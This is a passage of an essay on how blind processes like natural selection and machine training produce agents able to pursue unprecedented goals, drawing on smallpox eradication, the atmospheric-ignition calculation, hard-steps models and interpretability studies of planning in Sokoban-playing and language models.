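Repeating that success everywhere was beyond any individual and required institutions. WHO staff estimated that 977 million people lived in infected areas and that vaccinating them would cost ten cents each, or $97.7 million in total. The organisation's own smallpox budget for 1959 was $157,039, less than 0.2% of that, so nearly all the money and labour had to come from governments. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, the next chapter of the official history, describes what the later campaign needed: a dedicated unit in Geneva, regional offices, agreements with each infected country, regular surveillance reports, and donations of money and supplies. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox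 Eradication*, argue that this later phase grew out of earlier work, because progress against the disease between 1958 and 1967 sustained the international negotiations that produced the worldwide programme. Their account changes who deserves the credit, but it makes institutions more important, because people had to keep pursuing the goal through years of diplomacy before most of the work began.

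### A catastrophe that nobody could test

The smallpox campaign could fail in one country and try again, but the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to be right the first time about whether it would ignite the atmosphere. A nuclear explosion might heat the air so much that atomic nuclei in it would fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air, until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Edward Teller reportedly made calculations suggesting that this could happen. He took them to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the project's theoretical division. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view of Arthur Compton, another project leader, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

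In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report. They imagined a region of air at some very high temperature *T* and compared two rates. *G*(*T*) is the rate at which nuclear reactions release energy in the region, and *L*(*T*) is the rate at which the region loses energy as radiation. Burning can spread only if gains exceed losses, so the quantity to watch is the safety factor

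*S*(*T*) = *L*(*T*) / *G*(*T*)

As long as *S* stays above 1, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic one they considered plausible, and that the nuclei had an effective target area of two barns, about 16 times the peak measured in the laboratory for other particles striking nitrogen. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, because electrons take up much of the energy and radiate it away through the transparent air. The margin shrank at the highest temperatures, which worried them. But reaching those temperatures would have required much larger bombs than any then under consideration, and in a large enough volume of hot air another process would have removed still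 more energy.

This method can partly replace trial and error. A physicist who shows that even an exaggerated gain falls short of the loss does not need to know the true gain. But exaggeration protects only against wrong numbers, not against gaps in the reasoning. The report allowed that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way, and it called further work "highly desirable". Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, similarly warned before an underwater test in 1946 that even the best minds cannot imagine everything that might happen in new territory.

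The physicists had never seen an atmosphere burn, but they knew a good deal about the processes involved. They took the idea of an ignition point from ordinary fire, and reaction rates and radiation losses from laboratory work and established theory. They also needed an institution where experts could check one another's estimates, since Teller's first calculations had suggested that the atmosphere might ignite. The report was written after the first test, so it is better evidence of how people can judge such a danger than of exactly how the wartime physicists did so.

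Their goal was to prevent an outcome rather than to bring one about, but it was still a one-off goal.

### Foresight without clairvoyance

The foresight people show in these cases is prediction based on past events, and it may be wrong. Mesoudi (2007), in *Foresight in cultural evolution*, distinguishes it from clairvoyance, which would be knowledge of what is going to happen. Critics had argued that culture cannot evolve in a Darwinian way because people guide it deliberately. Mesoudi replies that a blind process like natural selection can produce creatures that make predictions, and that selection can still act on the results because many of the predictions fail.

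Mesoudi uses "foresight" broadly enough to include inherited biases, such as a honeybee's readiness to identify flowers first by smell, then by colour and then by shape. This bias doesn't require the bee to represent any future event. He treats the human ability to simulate scenarios that have never occurred as a separate kind of foresight. He grants that biological evolution has no equivalent to this ability, but adds that the simulations are probably error-prone because they draw on memory, which is unreliable.

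Mesoudi cites evidence from history and psychology that human plans are fallible. Thomas Edison expected people to use his phonograph mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music. In experiments, people regularly underestimate how long a task will take. Mesoudi also cites a long list of discoveries that came partly from accidents, including vaccination and radioactivity. Smallpox eradication and the atomic bomb therefore each depended on a finding that nobody had planned. He admits that historians may choose examples that suit their case and suggests a systematic study of inventions instead.

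The smallpox plan was fallible in this way. Zhdanov's report predicted success within ten years, and the accompanying draft resolution suggested four or five. The report also recommended finding cases quickly and isolating them, which resembled the method that later became central to the campaign. But the 1959 resolution left out case reporting and outbreak containment, and relied on mass vaccination. The campaign still succeeded because people could see where smallpox persisted and change their methods while keeping the same goal, whereas a mistaken judgement about the atmosphere would have left nobody alive to correct it.

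### Where the goals come from

Evolved feelings probably supplied much of the motivation in both cases. People fear disease and death, and they care about their children. These feelings make a world without smallpox attractive once somebody has thought of it, but they do not specify that goal. Somebody who fears smallpox might instead flee an outbreak, pray, or get vaccinated and stop worrying.

Learning within a lifetime can make the target more specific. In 1951, Zhdanov took charge of controlling infectious diseases in the Soviet Union. Soviet doctors had already eliminated smallpox transmission in the country and guinea worm in Central Asia. These successes led him to start a study of which other diseases might be eliminated. Because he had learned that elimination was possible, he could plan for it instead of only wishing for it.

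People also adopt goals from one another. Edward Jenner, who introduced vaccination, wrote around 1800 that it could remove smallpox from the earth, and in 1806 Thomas Jefferson told him that future peoples would know the disease only from history. Zhdanov opened his 1958 report with Jefferson's words. This shows that an aim can outlive the people who first held it, but not that Zhdanov got the idea from Jefferson, since he chose the quotation partly to please his American hosts.

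This requires some way to get another person to think about a situation that is not present. Gärdenfors (2021), in *Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure*, calls thoughts about things that are neither present nor recently experienced *detached representations*, and argues that language about events allows people to cooperate towards future goals. Corballis (2019), in *Language, Memory, and Mental Time Travel*, writes that he once believed only humans could mentally revisit the past or imagine the future, but evidence from rats, ravens and other animals changed his mind. He now thinks that the ability to share such thoughts distinguishes humans more clearly than the thoughts themselves do. This plausibly explains why one-off goals are so hard to find in other species. Even if a chimpanzee imagined an unprecedented outcome, it could not recruit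 others to pursue it or pass the goal on to its descendants.

Copying might also explain how people come to value an outcome for its own sake, which the by-product argument from planning does not explain. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe how people learn to like chili peppers, which contain a chemical that deters mammals by causing pain in the mouth. Researchers tried to give rats a taste for chilies by rewarding them, but failed. People acquire the taste by watching others enjoy the peppers, and they come to experience the burning as pleasant rather than becoming numb to it. In this case, social learning changes what people want despite an inborn aversion.

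Boyd and colleagues think that selection favoured this openness because useful customs are often hard to understand, so a learner who waited for an explanation would miss many of them. The same openness lets people adopt goals that do nothing for reproduction. They suggest that people's tendency to copy the prestigious may explain why some risk their lives to climb icy peaks or seek spiritual perfection in celibate seclusion. The chili case is good evidence that copying can create a lasting desire, but liking a food is very different from devoting one's life to a single outcome, and the explanation of mountaineers and monks is more speculative. The smallpox case is also inconclusive, because the argument in the 1958 resolution was about cost, and a government could vote for it simply to save money.

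### The case for individual reasoning

Researchers also disagree about what enables humans to achieve such goals. John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that humans occupy a *cognitive niche*, meaning that they live by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating. In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker (2010) develops the idea to answer a puzzle raised by Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace could not see why selection would have given hunter-gatherers brains capable of philosophy and mathematics when they had no use for either, so he concluded that a superior intelligence must have intervened.

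Pinker replies that hunting and gathering already require a great deal of reasoning. He cites an account of Yanomamö hunters in South America searching for an armadillo. They recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, smoked it with slow-burning material from termite nests and sealed the other exits. After they had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. He then broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it on the ground to mark the distance and direction. They dug there and found the armadillo at once. Their use of the vine is good evidence of reasoning on the spot, but Pinker notes that earlier generations had passed down some of the other techniques.

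He proposes that people got from armadillos to physics by *metaphorical abstraction*, the reuse of ways of thinking about space and force for abstract subjects. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, and also that a light went from green to red. The same logic applies to both, since a messenger who has gone to Istanbul is no longer in Paris and a light that has gone to red is no longer green. Children extend such parallels in ways they are unlikely to have heard from adults, as when one asked for some reading "behind the dinner". The atmospheric calculation fits this account quite well, since it treats energy as something that flows into and out of a region.

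Pinker concedes that the evolved abilities are "insufficient for reasoning in modern institutions such as science and government". People naturally favour relatives and defer to authority, so a university needs a rule that a head of department may demand a bigger office but not agreement with a theory. The bomb project needed a similar rule for Teller's colleagues to check his work properly. Pinker's account therefore leaves a large role for education and institutions in both one-off cases, even though he gives reasoning the main role in human evolution.

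### The case for inherited know-how

Boyd and colleagues argue that the cognitive niche hypothesis overstates what individuals can work out on their own. Their best-known evidence is John Franklin's British Arctic expedition, which set out in 1845 and became trapped in the ice near King William Island. According to Boyd in *Culture*, all 129 men died, mostly from starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised families for at least 700 years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the local Netsilik people, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and he and his crew survived.

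The comparison is imperfect, because Franklin had far more men to feed and lead from tinned food may have weakened them. But it does show that intelligence, good equipment and a strong desire to live can be useless without the right knowledge.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide better evidence, because they already knew the Arctic. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, although its members remembered them, and the population shrank. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately and the population grew. They had been able to picture the tools they lacked and had good reason to want them, but they could not work out how to make them. A defender of the cognitive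 niche could answer that a small group contains few inventors, but would then be conceding that individual ability is not enough.

Pinker sees learning from others mainly as a way to spread the benefits of discoveries. Boyd and colleagues reply that making knowledge easier to acquire through copying does not by itself make a population better at adapting. Suppose knowing how to hunt locally is worth 10 units and the effort of working it out subtracts 2, so a person who works it out gains 8. A rare imitator avoids that effort and gains nearly 10. But as imitators multiply, more of them copy other imitators, and their information is more often out of date. Imitation spreads until only 80% of imitators have useful information. Their average gain is then also 8, so the population does no better than it did without copying.

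Culture raises average fitness only if it also improves what people know. People can improve their knowledge by working things out for themselves when the evidence is clear and copying when it is not, by making small changes to the best existing version of a tool, such as a bow, and by combining the practices of several successful people without knowing which details matter. On this view, a custom can work even if nobody understands why. For example, women in Fiji avoid certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which reduces fish poisoning at a dangerous time. They agree about which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons.

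Boyd and colleagues also tell a story that supports both sides. Greenland hunters could not use guns from their kayaks because the boats veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer set out to solve the problem and, after a first attempt failed, fastened a board to the stern to imitate a ship's rudder. The board was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made cruder copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden boards turned out to steady the kayaks, and hunters improved them over the next 50 years. Reimer had a clear goal and reasoned by analogy, but the solution depended on imitation and an accident.

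### What selection on brains can explain

The history of smallpox is a rough test of whether brains alone were enough to achieve a one-off goal. Jenner could conceive of eradicating the disease in 1800 about as well as Zhdanov could in 1958, and human brains had hardly changed in between. But by 1958 there were vaccines that kept in hot climates, countries that had already eliminated the disease, and an assembly that could commit governments to a programme. Selection on brains alone therefore does not explain how people achieved this goal, although it may explain how one person could conceive of it.

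Accumulated know-how is not enough either. When people copy whatever has succeeded without understanding why, culture works like a blind process, so the recurrence requirement applies to it. Such copying can refine a harpoon, because hunters use harpoons every winter. It could not have produced the atmospheric calculation, because no one had ever ignited the atmosphere, so there were no earlier attempts to copy or avoid. The physicists had to use knowledge that others had accumulated from repeatable experiments to represent an event that no one had ever experienced. This is the step that the cognitive niche explains best.

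Smaller one-off goals require much less. A hunter who breaks a branch to trap a monkey relies on his own planning and some local knowledge, and doesn't need an assembly's approval. The claim that selection on brains produced agents able to pursue one-off goals is reasonable for goals of this size, but becomes less accurate as goals grow beyond what one person can learn or do.

Brains and culture also shaped each other, so they are harder to separate than the dispute suggests. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, argue that our ancestors were already intelligent and somewhat dependent on tools, and that growing dependence on culture then changed the human life course, including by lengthening childhood. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022) attributes advanced human thinking largely to selection for passing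 on culture efficiently. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* (2020) gives the brain an even smaller role. It proposes that small changes to an ape-like mind, in attention, working memory and social tolerance, were enough to start the process, and that reading and mathematics then developed because people built environments in which children could learn them. If that is right, most of the difference between Konopinski's calculation and anything an ape can do comes from what people built and taught.

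## Was the evolution of foresight likely or a lucky accident?

Human beings prove that blind selection can produce agents able to pursue one-off goals. They would prove this even if selection had failed everywhere else, so their existence is weak evidence of how often it succeeds. If foresight evolves on most planets with animals, a blind process probably produces it easily wherever it is useful. If it evolves on only one such planet in a billion, humans exist through extraordinary luck, and another blind process might run for a very long time without producing anything similar.

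### Every observer descends from a success

Several philosophers and engineers have argued that, because evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, engineers, who can understand what they are doing, should manage it fairly soon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this argument assumes evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, even if that happened on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because an observation requires an observer.

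Imagine two universes, each with a trillion planets that have life. In the first, foresight evolves on one in 10 of these planets, or 100 billion. In the second, it evolves on one in a billion, or 1,000. In both universes, everyone with foresight finds that it evolved on their own planet. Suppose one of them initially considers the two universes equally probable. Philosophers disagree about whether that person's existence should change the odds.

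According to the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in some group. If the group contains only beings who can ask the question, every member lives on a successful planet in both universes, so the odds stay even. Under the *self-indication assumption*, a person's existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The first universe has 100 million times as many successful planets, so the odds become 100 million to one in its favour.

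Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, multiply the probability that somebody with exactly the reasoner's memories exists by the probability that the reasoner is that person out of all observers. A larger population raises the first and lowers the second by the same factor, which leaves only the probability that at least one observer arises anywhere. The reasoner's existence therefore counts only against universes likely to be empty. If both universes had only a million planets each, it would count against the second, which would have only about one chance in 1,000 of containing any observers.

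| Way of reasoning | Odds for the first universe, a trillion planets each | Odds for the first universe, a million planets each |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling assumption | Even | Even |
| Brewer and colleagues | Even | About 1,000 to 1 |
| Self-indication assumption | 100 million to 1 | 100 million to 1 |

The self-sampling result depends on who belongs in the group. If the group included every conscious animal, and animals without foresight greatly outnumbered those with it, being one of the few with foresight would favour the first universe about as strongly as the self-indication assumption does.

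The self-indication assumption would settle the question in favour of easy evolution, but its consequences are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom note that its users should bet on easy evolution even if all the biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. They should also be certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like themselves if they ever gave that idea any positive probability. Some philosophers accept these results. Anyone who thinks that biology should be able to change the answer needs evidence beyond what the selection effect guarantees we will observe.

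### Abilities that evolved more than once

Every ability that observers needed must have evolved at least once among their ancestors, but it need not have evolved in a separate lineage. Biologists call such repetition *convergent evolution*, and it is the best evidence about how easily complex cognition arises.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved complex learning separately from apes. Cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus, have no hippocampus, but the review *Time in mind* reports that they can remember the circumstances in which they learned something.

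A second origin is powerful evidence against extreme rarity. If an ability takes an average of β years to arise, the chance that it will arise in another lineage within τ years is

1 − *e*^(−τ/β)

Assuming foresight arises at a constant rate, the chance that it evolves at least once in 560 million years is 43% if the average wait is a billion years, but 0.6% if the average wait is 100 billion. Several independent origins would be even stronger evidence against the longer wait.

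But the lineages were not fully independent. They all inherited neurons and lived on Earth, with its favourable climate and geology. Shulman and Bostrom compare the case with eyes, which evolved many times but always used light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, all already present in the common ancestor. The wormlike ancestor may likewise have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible and was extremely unlikely to evolve. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* cites evidence that central nervous systems arose separately in the vertebrate and insect branches of the animal kingdom. If so, the unlikely feature they inherited would have to be in the nerve cells themselves or the genes that control them.

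Similar behaviour may also come from different mechanisms. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens scored about as well as adult great apes, but declines to conclude that the two think alike. This matters because some mechanisms may be impossible to extend. A chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards general intelligence, and an octopus brain might be a dead end in the same way. The evidence for convergence is therefore good for memory, flexible learning and perhaps short-range planning, but no other living lineage has shown the open-ended planning that people use to pursue one-off goals.

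### One lineage of improvisers

By Cosmides and Tooby's count, only the human lineage has developed improvisational intelligence. The selection effect makes a count of one hard to interpret, because nobody could ever observe a count of zero. If such lineages arise independently of one another, and a planet like Earth should have produced μ of them by now on average, observers would find exactly one with probability

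μ*e*^(−μ) / (1 − *e*^(−μ))

This probability is 3% when μ is 5, 58% when μ is 1, and more than 99% when μ is one in 100 or one in a billion. Our being alone is therefore evidence against human-like foresight being very easy to evolve, but we can't use it to tell whether such foresight is moderately or extremely rare.

Human-like intelligence seems to have evolved only once, but this is weaker evidence that it was unlikely to evolve if the first species to have it prevents others from evolving it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that it may have evolved several times among our close relatives before our own species took over the niche. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Neanderthals are also weak evidence of a separate origin, because they may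 have inherited most of their intelligence from an ancestor they shared with us.

### The timing of hard steps

The dates of evolutionary events provide a different kind of evidence. Intelligent life took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, which is roughly as long as a planet like Earth can support life around the Sun. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter reasoned that if intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, it should have appeared here much earlier. The two timescales are also unlikely to match by chance, since the processes that age a star seem unrelated to those that produce a brain. He therefore concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star's lifetime allows. On the few planets where it does evolve, it must appear before the planet becomes uninhabitable, and will probably appear late in that period.

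Carter attributed the slowness to *hard steps*, necessary evolutionary changes that each take longer on average than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing *n* of them in order by time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period of length *T*, the share that have done so by time *t* is therefore

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

and the average time left over is *T*/(*n* + 1). If Earth has 5.5 billion habitable years in all and 1.1 billion remain, four hard steps fit exactly. With seven, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. Carter first proposed one or two steps, when scientists expected life on Earth to last much longer, and raised the number to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

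The dates are weak evidence of how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Three of the locks take an average of one, 10 and 100 hours to pick. Almost everyone fails, but those who succeed spend about the same time on each of these three locks, and would do so even if one took a million years on average, because anyone who took longer ran out of time.

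The model is more informative about which steps could have required luck. Hard steps tend to spread out over billions of years, so two of them are very unlikely to fall within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom infer that this period contained at most one hard step. If the origin of life or of complex cells took extraordinary luck, planets with foresightful agents would be rare, but that would not make it hard for selection to turn an ape-like mind into a human one.

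### How much the dates can prove

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the rates of four transitions from their dates. In their main example, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life began 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells appeared 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction appeared 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence evolved recently. For each transition, they considered average waiting times from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years and gave every tenfold range the same initial probability. They also corrected for the fact that observers could not have evolved on a planet where the sequence failed.

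Before the dates were included, the model gave an 18% probability to rates that would give an Earth-like planet more than a 1% chance of completing all four transitions in time. Including the dates lowered that probability to 0.03%. The dates are strong evidence against very fast rates, since fast transitions would not have taken hundreds of millions of years, but not against extremely slow ones, since these would produce much the same history on any planet with observers.

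The conclusion that intelligence is rare therefore depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose a range that extends so far that, once the dates have ruled out the fast rates, most of what remains consists of waits far longer than the Earth will last. If they had stopped at 10 billion years for each transition, half the final probability would have gone to rates that give a planet more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. They consider that limit unrealistically low, since some transitions may have required a rare combination of many separate changes. This is a reasonable argument for taking extreme rarity seriously, but it comes from ideas about biochemistry rather than from the dates.

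Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. Researchers usually identify hard steps by looking for events that happened only once, but evidence of other occurrences may have disappeared. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their light-harvesting structures by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, their fossils would not have revealed a second origin.

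Mills and colleagues offer another explanation for our late arrival. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago. On this account, intelligence could not have appeared during the first 91% of Earth's history, however easily it might evolve in the right conditions.

This greatly weakens the argument from Carter's coincidence, but it is not evidence that the final step was easy. If the period suitable for humans began 400 million years ago and has a billion years left, we arrived less than a third of the way through it. That date is only about 1.3 times as probable under an easy step with an average wait of 400 million years as under an extremely hard one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a similar idea by allowing the last two transitions only after oxygen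 rose. More than 60% of the probability still went to rates that give a planet less than one chance in a trillion. Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model and acknowledge that the rise of oxygen may itself have been improbable.

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) accept that earlier lists of hard steps are open to question and offer, as a conjecture, two of their own: the genetic code and symbolic language. Each required a code and a system for interpreting it to develop together, since neither is much use without the other. If they are right about language, the ability to pursue shared goals such as eradicating smallpox would be rarer in the universe than the planning a lone hunter needs to trap a monkey.

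### What carries over to engineered training

How much evolution's luck matters for AI depends on which steps needed it. Engineers can run computers on electricity, so they do not have to repeat the origin of life, the evolution of complex cells or the rise of oxygen. If those were the hard steps, foresight could be extremely rare in the universe and still easy to produce by training. Luck in the design of neurons or the organisation of brains would be more relevant, because a training process might have to find something equivalent. Complex cognition evolved more than once, and there has been at most one hard step since our split from chimpanzees. Both findings count against long runs of luck in the later stages, but not against a single lucky design at the start.

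The number of attempts evolution needed affects how much computation it would take to rerun it. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, before any reduction from a more efficient search. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a million, the expected amount of computation is a million times higher. But evolution's odds cannot simply be applied to an engineered search, because engineers choose what to reward, whereas natural selection was not directed at intelligence and much of it favored other traits, such as resistance to parasites.

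The selection effect does not apply to ordinary training runs either. Developers exist whether or not a given run produces a planner, so they can count how often runs succeed and how often they fail.

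## Has training already produced planners that nobody designed?

Besides counting how often training succeeds, researchers can record every number a trained network computes, so they do not have to infer planning from behaviour alone, as raven researchers usually do. The most detailed evidence comes from networks that play games. Language models offer a different kind of evidence, because a user can give them a goal in words, even one nobody has ever achieved.

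### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box back, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The agent is a neural network of a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, and it learned by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. Some game-playing programs, such as MuZero, plan because their designers gave them a world model and a procedure for searching its predictions, but this agent has neither built in.

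Networks of this type already behaved like planners. They outperformed MuZero at Sokoban and played better when given extra time to compute. But a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions for calling the agent a planner: it must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

To find plans, the experimenters used *probes*, simple classifiers for reading a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. One kind of probe predicted from those 32 numbers whether the agent would step onto that square later in the level, and from which side. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Each probe had five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never.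 The experimenters could check these predictions only after the agent had finished playing.

A powerful probe might work out the future by itself, in which case its success would not be evidence about the network. To guard against this, Bush and colleagues gave each probe only 160 adjustable numbers and trained other probes on the board alone for comparison. The probes that read the network's activity did far better. They improved very little when they could also read the activity for the eight surrounding squares, which suggests that the network stores information about a square's future at the matching place in its memory.

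The answers for all the squares together trace routes from boxes to targets, and these routes change as the network computes. In one level, a box's route at first led down through a corridor. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few rounds of computation, the route changed to a longer one. In another level, the routes for two boxes at first led to the same target, which was the only one that one of the boxes could reach. The other box's route then changed to a different target. These examples suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but the experimenters chose them from levels they had designed for the purpose, so the examples do not show how often such revisions happen.

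### Extra time and edited plans

The network performs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds. Over those rounds, the probes' readings became more accurate, meaning that the plan in the network came closer to what the agent eventually did. They also saved a copy of the network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The copies with the most readable plans tended to solve the most additional levels when given extra time, as we would expect if extra time helps because the network uses it to improve its plans.

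These findings are correlations, so the experimenters also changed the plans directly. They built levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They then altered the network's activity to push the probes' output towards "never" for squares on the short route, and towards the required direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They edited the agent's own planned path in 200 levels and a box's planned path in 200. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random settings.

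| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied widely from one probe to another, so the modest advantage for box paths in the first layer is the least reliable result. The difference in the third layer is very large. The agent also had to finish the level, so the edits did more than confuse it. The experimenters specified only the start of the long route, and the agent supplied the rest.

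### The search procedure

The order in which the routes grow suggests that the network searches from both ends. Pieces of a route extend forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they join. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which differs from the forward search that designers usually build into game-playing programs. Searching from both ends can greatly reduce the number of sequences to consider. With three choices for each push, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 pushes, but only about 118,000 sequences of 10 pushes from the two ends combined.

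Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found part of the mechanism behind such a search. Some parts of the network's memory each represent a push in one direction. The connections between them encode how each push would change a box's position, which lets the network extend a route square by square. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative value travels back along it and erases the last few steps, and an alternative can then replace it. This is better evidence of evaluation than the selected examples, because it explains how a bad plan disappears. The connections also form part of a world model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues would suggest that a very competent agent has such a model, although the theorem's assumptions exclude irreversible moves like Sokoban's.

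An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that the network's plan predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The agent also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more rounds of computation before it had to commit itself. The researchers showed that training encouraged this circling. So a procedure that only reinforces rewarded moves had produced both a way of planning and a way of gaining time to plan.

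Nobody designed the search, but people chose conditions that suited it. They gave the network a memory laid out like the board and several rounds of computation per move, and trained it on a game where short-sighted moves can lead to failure. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different network design, and preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

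The goal in Sokoban is also an old one for the agent, since training rewarded the same kind of success in every level. Only the arrangement of walls, boxes and targets is new. The agent can foresee an irreversible mistake in a level it has never seen, but it could practise on a very large number of other levels where that kind of mistake was possible, and it could ruin many of them and still continue training.

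### Chess moves and rhymes

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, but Bush and colleagues point out that Jenner's team did not investigate whether the network could plan more broadly.

A language model is harder to interpret because pretraining scores it only on the next fragment of text. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of the calculations inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the cases they studied was how the model writes rhyming verse. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". By the line break, the model was already representing words that would rhyme, and it then wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit".

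Next-word training can favour looking ahead even though it never scores a whole line. In human verse, the early words of a line depend partly on the rhyme the poet is heading for, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words better.

The original evidence was thin. In a grant report on the funding website Manifund, researchers complained that Anthropic had offered one piece of evidence from a single prompt. Their follow-up, *What's the plan?* (2026), tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and found signs of planning in them. The researchers mainly used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity. By steering a model towards a sound such as "-ight", they could change the rhyme it later produced.

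*Where's the Plan?*, another 2026 paper, found less evidence of planning in small models. It used probes to test whether models represent the coming rhyme word at the line break. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model clearly did. In the smaller models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, the measured effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The two findings may be compatible, since a model can respond to steering towards a sound without normally choosing a word at the line break. Results from both methods are also hard to interpret because the last word of the first line fixes the rhyme, so a network that merely keeps track of that sound will contain information about the word to come. *Where's the Plan?* therefore calls the representations "planning-compatible". The evidence that models choose a rhyme in advance is fairly good for the larger models and mixed for the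 smaller ones. Even in the larger models, the target is only one line away, and choosing a target is simpler than comparing several routes to it, which the Sokoban network appears to do.

### Agents that evolve by mutation alone

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute ran experiments without any reward, so their experiments are closer to natural selection than reinforcement learning is. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes their grid worlds, one of which has 1,024 by 1,024 squares and 10,000 agents. Each agent is controlled by a small neural network that stays fixed during the agent's life. When an agent reproduces, random mutations alter the offspring's copy of the network. Agents that gather enough food and water leave more offspring.

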